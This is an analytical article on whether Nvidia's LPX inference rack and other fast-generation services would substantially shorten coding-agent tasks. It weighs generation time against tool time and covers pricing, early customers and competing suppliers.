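Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, sends the model the request and a list of commands it can use. The model reasons about the problem and writes a command that searches the code for a function name. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context. Over the next few steps, the model reads a file, writes an edit and runs the tests. If a test fails, the error message also goes into the context, and the model reads more code or tries another edit. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of another command. Fixing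 one bug with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, takes dozens of requests to the model, as Yu and Nathan explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (2026).

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of coding-agent work. It covers 357,161 steps from 43 developers who used Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in their daily work. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls it makes. Nearly every step enlarges the context, by about 1,800 tokens on average, so 50 steps can add 90,000 tokens. At the median, a step reads 119,000 tokens from the KV cache, processes 875 new ones and generates only 214. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary, which happened in about one session in ten.

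### Nvidia's argument

Nvidia's case for the LPX in coding comes down to four statements:

1. Agents generate many tokens.
2. They generate them in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before.
3. Generation takes up most of the time.
4. Faster generation therefore makes the whole task faster.

Nvidia writes of "hundreds or thousands of inference steps" in its press release, and argues in its post on scaling that delays compound across hundreds of requests. Its main example depends on generation taking most of the time, though Nvidia never quite states this. Nvidia calculates that generating 5,000 tokens takes 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second and about 1.5 seconds on the LPX rack, without including any time for running tools. It also says that popular agent tools run "closer to 60 tokens per second".

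Zhu and colleagues' totals come to 523 output tokens per step and roughly 4,700 per user request, close to Nvidia's figure of 5,000. But the agent spreads those tokens over about nine steps, with tool calls in between. Hundreds of steps are normal only in long sessions. The average session had about 84 steps, and one in a hundred had more than 1,100.

There is strong evidence that agents work in sequence. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 10% of turns contain more than one tool call. *SPORK* (2026) reports that 15% to 25% of tool calls could run in parallel with the previous one, on a set of general assistant tasks and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Extra chips that serve other users can't shorten such a sequence of steps.

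### Where the time goes

It is much less clear whether generation takes most of the time. In the developers' daily work, tools took 60% of the response time and generation 41% (the two overlap slightly). Both figures need some adjustment. Tool time includes waiting for the user to answer questions, as well as calls to sub-agents, which are further copies of the model working on part of the task. Faster generation would shorten those calls too. Generation time includes the wait for the first token. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate that wait at 3.1 seconds per step, about as long as Codex needs to generate its median output of 184 tokens.

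The average also combines two very different kinds of request. Median generation time per request was 28.8 seconds and median tool time was 0.3 seconds, so faster generation would make most requests feel much quicker. But the 4% of tool calls that ran longer than a minute, mainly slow builds, tests and sub-agents, took 85% of all tool time.

Benchmark studies differ just as widely:

- Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, found that tools took 39% of the time on average across three coding benchmarks.
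- Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, measured 13% to 48% with three harnesses, and up to another 9% for the harness itself.
- Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, ran 144 software tasks with Claude Code. The model took 40–45% of the time, tools 13–24%, and starting the agent and its isolated environment most of the rest.
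- *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives tools 54% to 73% for agents that had to run code within a time limit.
- Artificial Analysis (2026) put tools at only about 12% on AA-Briefcase, an agent benchmark separate from its coding index.

If generation became instantaneous, the remaining time would set the limit:

largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent on generation)

The table applies this to each study. The limits are somewhat too high because all model time is counted as generation, including the wait for the first token.

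| Study | Model's share of time | Tools' share | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 41% | 60% | 1.7x |
| Choi and colleagues | 61% | 39% | 2.6x |
| Park and colleagues | 43–87% | 13–48% | 1.8–7.7x |
| Zheng and colleagues | 40–45% | 13–24% | 1.7–1.8x |
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 27–46% | 54–73% | 1.4–1.9x |
| Artificial Analysis | Up to 88% | 12% | 8.3x |

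A service that kept environments ready in advance would avoid much of the start-up time that Zheng and colleagues measured. Without that start-up time, the limit on the speedup for their tasks rises to between 2.9x and 5.1x. The type of task matters even more. In the same study, tools took between 0% and 86% of the time after start-up, and running tests was the largest part of the time spent on shell commands.

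Generation's share of the agent's time also shrinks as the model gets faster. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* compares versions of the open model Qwen that each generated roughly 300 tokens per step. The 35-billion-parameter version ran at 127 tokens per second and the 397-billion-parameter version at 70. The smaller model was 1.8 times as fast but completed only 18% more steps per minute, because tools took 70% of its time.

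Choi and colleagues tested the effect of model speed more directly by recording an agent's work on SWE-bench and replaying it with the model's responses slowed. Tripling the response time made tasks take 1.5 times as long with two CPU cores for the tools and 2.6 times as long with eight. Conversely, making the slowed model three times as fast would speed up the work by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, depending on the number of cores. Extra cores helped most when the model was fast, so a company that buys fast generation may also have to buy more CPUs.

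### Calculating the time for a task

A simple formula brings these parts together:

task time = steps × (prefill + tokens ÷ speed + tool time)

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) estimates task times for a coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second, using nearly the same sum plus network delays.

A coding agent might need 100 steps to finish a task, each with 500 generated tokens, 0.5 seconds of prefill and 5 seconds of tool time. At 60 tokens per second, a step takes 0.5 + 8.3 + 5 = 13.8 seconds and the whole task takes about 23 minutes. At 870 tokens per second, roughly the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Cerebras in August, the task takes 10.1 minutes. At the LPX rack's 3,431 tokens per second, it takes 9.4 minutes. Prefill and tool time alone take 9.2 minutes, so faster generation can't reduce the total below that.

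The 500 tokens are close to the average in the developers' trace. Half a second of prefill is reasonable as long as the KV cache is still in GPU memory. *CODA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) simulated the same trace on a small GPU cluster and found a median start-up time of 0.32 seconds when the cache was still there. Tool time is the least certain input, because its median in the trace is 0.1 seconds per step but its average is 16.8 seconds.

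Most of the saving comes from the first increase in speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode with up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, but it doesn't shorten the wait for the first token. Going from 60 to 150 tokens per second would cut the example from 23.1 to 14.7 minutes. Those 8.4 minutes are about 60% of what the LPX rack would save. The fourfold increase in speed from Cerebras to the LPX would save 43 seconds.

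Other tasks give very different results:

| Each of the 100 steps | 60 tokens/s | 870 tokens/s | 3,431 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens, 5 s of tools | 23.1 min | 10.1 min | 9.4 min |
| 500 tokens, 38.5 s of tools | 78.9 min | 66.0 min | 65.2 min |
| 5,000 tokens, 5 s of tools | 148 min | 18.7 min | 11.6 min |
| 5,000 tokens, 0.5 s of tools | 141 min | 11.2 min | 4.1 min |

The second row uses 38.5 seconds of tool time per turn, a figure from SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long coding jobs. Yu and colleagues counted an average of 242 turns and 9,315 seconds of tool time in its published runs. Faster generation barely shortens a step with that much tool time. In the last row, with long reasoning and quick tools, the LPX rack is 34 times as fast as a service at 60 tokens per second and 2.7 times as fast as one at 870.

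Steps of 5,000 tokens are unusual, however. In the developers' trace, 90% of steps stayed below about 1,700 tokens with Claude Code and 940 with Codex. The bottom rows apply to a model that reasons at length before every action, or an agent that writes large amounts of code between tests.

### When hours become minutes

Nvidia promises coding "in minutes versus hours" in the same sentence in which it claims a fourfold lead over the nearest alternative platform, but a fourfold gain could not turn hours into minutes for most tasks. A two-hour task would still take at least half an hour, and longer if tools accounted for part of the two hours. The "hours" must therefore refer to a much slower service than that platform.

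The claim can be true when the LPX rack is compared with a service that generates 60 tokens per second. That service would take an hour to generate 216,000 tokens, and the rack would take 63 seconds. The claim also requires the agent to generate hundreds of thousands of tokens one after another, and its tools and prefill to take only minutes in total. The last two rows of the table meet both conditions. The average SWE-Marathon run doesn't meet the second, because its tools alone take more than two and a half hours.

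The model also has to be good enough for the job. The figure of 3,431 tokens per second is for Gemma 4 31B, which does poorly on hard coding benchmarks. For models with trillions of parameters, Nvidia projects 400 tokens per second. At that speed, the time in the last row would fall from 141 minutes to 22.5, which still fits the claim. The ordinary case in the first row would take 11.3 minutes.

An example with a strong model falls between these cases. In June, Artificial Analysis estimated that Claude Fable 5 would take 28.5 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, generating 139,000 output tokens at 91 tokens per second and spending 3.1 minutes running tools. The same work would take about 9 minutes at 400 tokens per second and under 4 minutes at 3,431.

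Nvidia's claim is exaggerated as a description of coding in general, because most coding requests don't take hours. Among the developers whom Zhu and colleagues followed, the median request took 38 seconds, the average was 4.3 minutes, and only one in a hundred took more than 44 minutes. Longer jobs may be more common now than in these data, which end in June. In February, OpenAI described its frontier models as able to work on their own for hours, days or weeks. For jobs like these, Nvidia's claim is plausible when the agent mostly reasons and writes, but wrong when it mostly waits for tests, builds or training runs.

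### Other ways to shorten the wait

A company with many independent tasks can run many slower agents at once. In the 23-minute example, ten agents at 60 tokens per second would finish ten tasks in 23 minutes, while a single agent at 3,431 would need 94 minutes to do them one after another. GPUs serving large batches suit this and use less energy per token. Running agents in parallel doesn't help someone waiting for one particular result. Someone also has to divide the work and combine the results, which is difficult when the tasks affect the same code.

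A fast agent needs to keep its KV cache between steps. Jiang and colleagues found that losing the cache raised the median start-up time from 0.32 to 8.8 seconds in a simulation of A100 GPUs. If that happened at every step, the example task would take 23 minutes even at 3,431 tokens per second, the same as at 60 tokens per second with a working cache. Newer chips would rebuild the cache faster. The services in the developers' trace already get most of the benefit of caching, since they took 95.7% of their input from a cache. Most of the misses came after a user had paused.

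The software around the model can matter as much as the chip. When OpenAI went from about 65 to nearly 1,000 tokens per second with Codex-Spark, its processing of each request became the bottleneck, according to Yu and Nathan. OpenAI had been reprocessing the whole conversation at every step. Keeping a connection open and sending only what was new made agent loops up to 40% faster. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) describes the same problem with a coding model that runs at 950 tokens per second. Cognition rewrote its tools for checking code and running commands, which saved up to 2 seconds per step. Over 100 steps, that saves up to 200 seconds, nearly five times what the example gains by going from 870 to 3,431 tokens per second.

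Tools can also start before the agent calls them. Yu and colleagues built a system that predicts the agent's next commands and runs them in isolated copies of the workspace. It keeps a result only if the agent then asks for that command and the files the command read haven't changed. This made work 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks. It should combine well with fast generation, because it reduces the time spent waiting for tools, which a faster chip doesn't.

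An agent can also finish sooner by generating fewer tokens. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 took 8.8 minutes per task at medium reasoning effort and 17.7 at the maximum, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The choice of agent can make an even larger difference. In *AgentTime* (2026), where agents were asked to rewrite existing programs, Opus 4.8 in Claude Code ran for 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 in Codex for 17.5. Some of the longer runs may have produced better programs. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* notes that an agent with a fast model can still be slower overall if it takes more steps or uses more tools.

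### Doing more in the same time

A user willing to wait as long as before can have the agent do more work. Nvidia argues that faster generation leaves more time to inspect files, test code and verify results. In the 23 minutes that the example takes at 60 tokens per second, an agent running at 3,431 tokens per second could complete 245 steps instead of 100. It could complete 228 at 870 tokens per second, because tools by then take up most of each step.

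Faster generation makes room for many more reasoning tokens, but far fewer extra steps. If the agent still takes 100 steps, it could generate about 28,600 tokens per step on the LPX rack, compared with 500 before, without lengthening the task. It could draft several versions of an edit and compare them, or have a second copy of the model review the code before running any tests. Checks that only require reading and reasoning take little time at this speed, but a slow test suite still takes just as long to run.

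Some evidence suggests that more reasoning improves the result. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 on Artificial Analysis's coding index at maximum effort and below 63 at lower settings. If maximum effort takes about twice as long as medium, as it did with Opus 4.8, hardware that made the whole task twice as fast would give the higher score in the time medium takes now. The gain from going far beyond today's maximum is unknown. More attempts don't always mean more progress. Zheng and colleagues found that in at least 85% of tasks the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and these repeats took 7% to 21% of the total time.

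Developers of fast agents may also use the speed to shorten waits. OpenAI set up Codex-Spark to make small, targeted edits and to run tests only if the user asks. This suits a developer who watches each change and corrects it at once, but it leaves them more of the checking.

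## Who sells and buys fast inference

Two cloud companies, Nebius and Groq, have announced plans to sell inference run on LPX racks. In early December 2026, Nebius still described its service as upcoming, and Groq had given no launch date. The evidence so far that customers will pay for speed comes from services on other hardware.

### What Nebius has promised

Nebius rents out computing power for AI, and its Token Factory service runs open models that developers call over the internet. Nvidia said in its August statement that Nebius "plans to bring" the LPX to that service. Nebius's chief technology officer, Danila Shtan, sounded more definite in the same statement, calling the company "the first AI cloud bringing it to production". Developers would keep the programming interface they already use.

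Nebius says on its site that NVL72 and LPX racks "will run" on Token Factory, at first with "a subset of models". A customer would switch to the LPX by choosing a different model from the list, without a new software library or billing arrangement. Nebius doesn't name the models or give a starting date, a price or an expected speed. The only measured speed it quotes is the 3,400 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis recorded on Nvidia's own rack.

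Two days after Nvidia's August statement, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company expected to ship the LPX "in volume later this quarter to early adopters", with Nebius first. That quarter ended on 25 October, according to Nvidia's November results. If Nvidia kept to the schedule, Nebius had its first racks by then.

The largest cloud companies needed about a month to bring Vera Rubin into production, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). An LPX service will probably take longer, because engineers have to compile each model for the LPUs and, for large models, connect the racks to GPUs. The lack of a launch by December therefore doesn't mean that Nvidia delivered late. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reports that Nebius's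 quarterly revenue rose 571% but that it also had data centre delays. Those delays may or may not affect the LPX.

Nebius isn't a fully independent customer. In December 2024 it named Nvidia among the investors in a $700 million share placement, and Kress told investors in August that Nvidia had helped Nebius, CoreWeave and Nscale "build entire infrastructure businesses". She also described a new arrangement in which Nvidia guarantees smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue for part of a data centre's capacity, which helps them borrow, and takes a share of anything they earn above that minimum. Kress didn't say whether Nebius uses this arrangement. A supplier that invests in its customers can more easily find a first buyer for a new product, so Nebius's decision is fairly weak evidence of wider demand.

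### Groq as a customer for its own design

Groq plans to buy LPX hardware, which is descended from its own chips, and is working with Dell to install both LPX and NVL72 racks. In August it became an Nvidia Cloud Partner, which commits it to building and running systems to Nvidia's designs and standards. Groq says more than six million developers have built on GroqCloud, which generates trillions of tokens a week from data centres in North America, Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Nebius was the first to adopt the LPX, but Groq already has a large group of customers who chose it for speed.

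The new chips would let Groq serve the same models with much less hardware. Groq ran a 70-billion-parameter model at 330 tokens per second in July 2024, according to the programmer Willison's notes in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”*. Patel and Singh estimate that a model of that size took about 576 first-generation chips, but it would fit on 140 LP30s. The GPUs may matter even more to Groq, because they would let it serve models that were impractical on SRAM alone.

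Groq calls itself the only team with experience running LPUs in production at scale. It has run such a service for years, but its founder and many of its engineers now work for Nvidia. The announcement is inconsistent about timing. A Dell executive describes infrastructure that customers "can use today", but Groq, which is the better source on its own plans, writes about what will happen when it brings LPX capacity online.

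### Other customers and orders

Some coverage overstated the number of LPX customers. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* opens by describing the LPX, then calls Nebius, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI "the first customers". The mistake probably comes from Nvidia's launch blog, which lists all three companies as adopters of "Vera Rubin platform solutions". Each had adopted a different part of that platform, as the Techzine article explains further down.

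| Company | What it or Nvidia announced | LPX |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | LPX and NVL72 racks for Token Factory | Planned |
| Groq | LPX and NVL72 racks for its own cloud | Planned |
| CoreWeave | Spectrum-X Multiplane, a network that connects Vera Rubin racks | Not in the announcement |
| SpaceXAI | Vera CPUs, to run agents' tools and code | Not in the announcement |
| Amazon Web Services | Two million more GPUs, and Vera CPUs | Not in the announcement |

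CoreWeave or SpaceXAI could still buy LPX racks. SpaceXAI plans to build its future systems around Vera Rubin, and Nvidia counts the LPX as part of that platform.

At GTC in March, Nvidia said it would work closely with AI labs and developers of trillion-parameter models on what StorageReview calls "premium model serving", but the two adopters it named in August are both cloud companies. An order from a leading lab would be much stronger evidence of demand, because customers already pay the most for the labs' models.

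Nvidia has given no figure for LPX orders in its published remarks. In August, Kress said that every major cloud company, AI cloud and system manufacturer had ordered Vera Rubin. She put demand for server CPUs at about $20 billion, but for the LPX she gave only the shipping plan and the speed result. When an analyst asked how the LPX would affect growth, Nvidia answered that it suits uses that need high interactivity and low latency and complements the mainstream Vera Rubin systems, according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the call. Nvidia evidently regards the LPX as an addition for some customers rather than something every GPU buyer will need.

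The headline points of Nvidia's November results include the first shipments of the NVL72 but not the LPX. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. That is about 19% of the quarter's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue, close to the 20% that Kress had forecast. Some of the $20 billion may have come from LPX racks, but the total doesn't show how much.

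Supply could limit LPX sales as much as demand does. Kress expects a shortage of Nvidia's products until at least the end of the company's fiscal 2028. The LPX uses no HBM, which avoids one possible bottleneck, but customers who pair it with NVL72 racks would still depend on HBM supply.

Nvidia is also looking for uses outside language models. On 2 December, it published a proposal to use the LPX to identify errors in a running quantum computer, a task that requires answers within about 10 microseconds.

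### What customers pay for speed

The best-documented price for fast output comes from Anthropic, which launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 on 7 February 2026. Willison records the regular price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Fast mode cost $30 and $150, six times as much, for about 2.5 times the speed. A launch discount halved the fast price until 16 February. For inputs of more than 200,000 tokens, the full price of fast output rose to $225 per million.

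Nvidia assumed the same $150 per million tokens for the Ultra tier in its revenue projection. The figure is more plausible because Anthropic had already charged it. But Anthropic was selling one of the strongest models of the time, which customers could not get from a cheaper provider. An open model on Token Factory would face competition from every other company that hosts it.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, charged far less for a similar upgrade. In August 2025 it offered a version that generated 40 tokens per second instead of 10. The table compares both offers with the step between Nvidia's two highest tiers, which use the same model and context length.

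| Offer | Speed | Price compared with the slower version | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 turbo, August 2025 | 4x | 2x at launch, 4x from September | $5, then $10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5x | 6x after the launch discount | $150 |
| Nvidia's Ultra tier over Premium, projected | Not given | 3.3x | $150 |

The higher cost of serving smaller batches may explain part of the difference. In the earlier example of one Rubin GPU, cutting the batch from 256 users to 64 tripled each user's speed and reduced total output by only a quarter, which raises the operator's cost per token by a factor of about 1.3. Cutting it again to eight users made each user 2.45 times as fast but reduced total output by more than two-thirds, which raises the cost per token by a further factor of 3.3. Moonshot started from a very low speed, where extra speed is cheap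 to provide. If Anthropic's costs rose by a factor of 3.3, charging six times the price would still bring in about 1.8 times as much revenue from the same hardware. Neither company has published its real costs, and competition probably influenced both prices too.

A coding agent pays the higher price on its input as well as its output, and the input can cost more. Take the earlier task of 100 steps with 500 output tokens each, and suppose that each step reads 100,000 tokens from the cache and 875 new ones. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price, as is common, and fast mode multiplies that by six too, the bill is:

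| | Regular | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 output tokens | $1.25 | $7.50 |
| 10 million cached input tokens | $5.00 | $30.00 |
| 87,500 new input tokens | $0.44 | $2.63 |
| Total | $6.69 | $40.13 |
| Time for the task | 23.1 minutes | 14.7 minutes |

The customer pays about $33 more to save 8.4 minutes, or roughly $240 for each hour saved. That is reasonable when a service is down or several people are waiting for a fix, but expensive for an agent that works overnight. A task with long reasoning and little context would be much better value. With 5,000 output tokens in each step instead of 500, the customer pays about $90 more to save 83 minutes, or about $65 for each hour saved.

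Providers that sell LPX output could change this calculation by charging extra only for output tokens. In the 500-token example, more than four fifths of Anthropic's premium is for input. The LPX rack speeds up decode, and reading the cache on a GPU costs the operator the same whether or not the customer wants a fast answer.

StorageReview takes Anthropic's price as evidence that faster output brings in more revenue, but Anthropic hasn't said how many customers pay it. The company introduced fast mode as an early experiment and has kept offering one, so enough customers probably pay to justify keeping it. Newer Claude models have replaced Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's current price may differ from the $150 it charged in February.

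OpenAI's fast coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, offered customers more speed at some loss of quality. It generated more than 1,000 tokens per second at its launch on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI raised this to over 1,200 within ten days. OpenAI described it as a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, with a context limit of 128,000 tokens and no image input. When Willison asked both models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the regular model took much longer but drew a much better pelican. The launch shows that a leading lab considered speed worth a separate product, but the price was still unclear, so it is not evidence of how much customers would pay for that speed.

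Flat subscriptions are another way to sell fast output. In August 2025, Cerebras offered coding plans at $50 a month for up to 1,000 messages a day and $200 a month for up to 5,000. It claimed 2,000 tokens per second on a model with 480 billion parameters. Willison wondered at the time how much demand there would be for such speeds.

### Cerebras and other suppliers

Cerebras is the LPX's closest rival, and it had a leading lab as a customer months before Nvidia announced full production. Its wafer-sized processor, the WSE-3, is 57 times the size of Nvidia's H100 GPU and has 900,000 small cores and 44 GB of SRAM. One wafer has as much SRAM as 88 LP30s, and three have slightly more than an LPX rack.

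A wafer's main advantage is that it can run a medium-sized model without a network between chips. Gemma 4 31B takes 31 GB at 8 bits per weight, so it fits on one WSE-3 with 13 GB to spare, enough for the KV caches of about five users at 100,000 tokens each. On the LPX, the same weights take up 62 chips, which have to wait for one another. The LPX rack was still faster in the August comparison, but the tests ran under different conditions.

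Large models reduce this advantage. DeepSeek R1 takes up about 685 GB at 8 bits, so it must be split across at least 16 wafers, which have to pass results to one another. As on the LPX, any KV cache stored on a wafer leaves less room for weights.

Cerebras's customers have used its hardware in several products:

- Mistral, a French model developer, used it in early 2025 to run its 123-billion-parameter model in the chat service Le Chat, at over 1,100 tokens per second.
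- Cognition used it for the coding model SWE-1.5, which it described as 13 times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- OpenAI announced a partnership with Cerebras on 14 January 2026 and launched Codex-Spark on its hardware four weeks later.

OpenAI said that partnership would provide 750 megawatts of computing capacity in stages through 2028. At Hadidi's estimate of 96 kilowatts per rack, the same power would run about 7,800 LPX racks, more than the 6,000 Foxconn is expected to build in 2026, according to press reports. The comparison is rough because the 750 megawatts may include cooling and other equipment. Nvidia has announced no LPX contract close to that size.

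Nvidia's advantage is that it already does business with almost every company that runs a large AI service. A cloud company can add LPX racks beside the GPUs it already owns, with the same supplier and much of the same management software. This advantage matters less to developers, who call a model over the internet whichever chip runs it. Switching between Cerebras and an LPX service could take them little more than a new account and some testing.

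SambaNova was the fastest of the providers that Artificial Analysis listed for Gemma 4 31B in the autumn. Its chips combine SRAM with HBM and ordinary DRAM, so a single machine can hold much larger models than the same number of LPUs can, but the weights have to come from slower memory. SambaNova's 488 tokens per second is about a seventh of the LPX rack's result, but the company reached that speed on a public service.

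Taalas, a Canadian start-up, built one model directly into its hardware. In February 2026 it opened a public demonstration of Llama 3.1 8B running at 17,000 tokens per second, about five times as fast as the LPX rack, though the rack ran a model four times as large. To fit the model, Taalas stored its weights in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, which may reduce the quality of the answers. Taalas has to make a new chip to change models, whereas an operator can load a new model onto an LPX rack by compiling it. Llama 3.1 8B was 19 months old when the demonstration opened, a long time in this field. The approach suits a company that expects to use the same small model for years.

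Diffusion language models can also produce output faster. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many of them at each pass. If it fills a tenth of the positions each time, it finishes the text in ten passes, while an ordinary model needs one pass per token unless it uses speculative decoding. Each pass involves more arithmetic, but a GPU serving a few users has plenty of unused computing capacity. Diffusion therefore reduces the need for the very fast memory that Groq and Cerebras sell.

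In June 2026, Google released DiffusionGemma, an open diffusion model with 26 billion parameters. Willison used a free copy hosted by Nvidia and received 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, about 550 per second including network delay. That is faster than SambaNova runs Gemma 4 31B, though DiffusionGemma is a smaller model and this was a single request. Quality has been the weak point of diffusion models so far. Google compared an earlier one, from 2025, with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, and customers who pay $150 per million tokens expect much better answers than Flash-Lite's.
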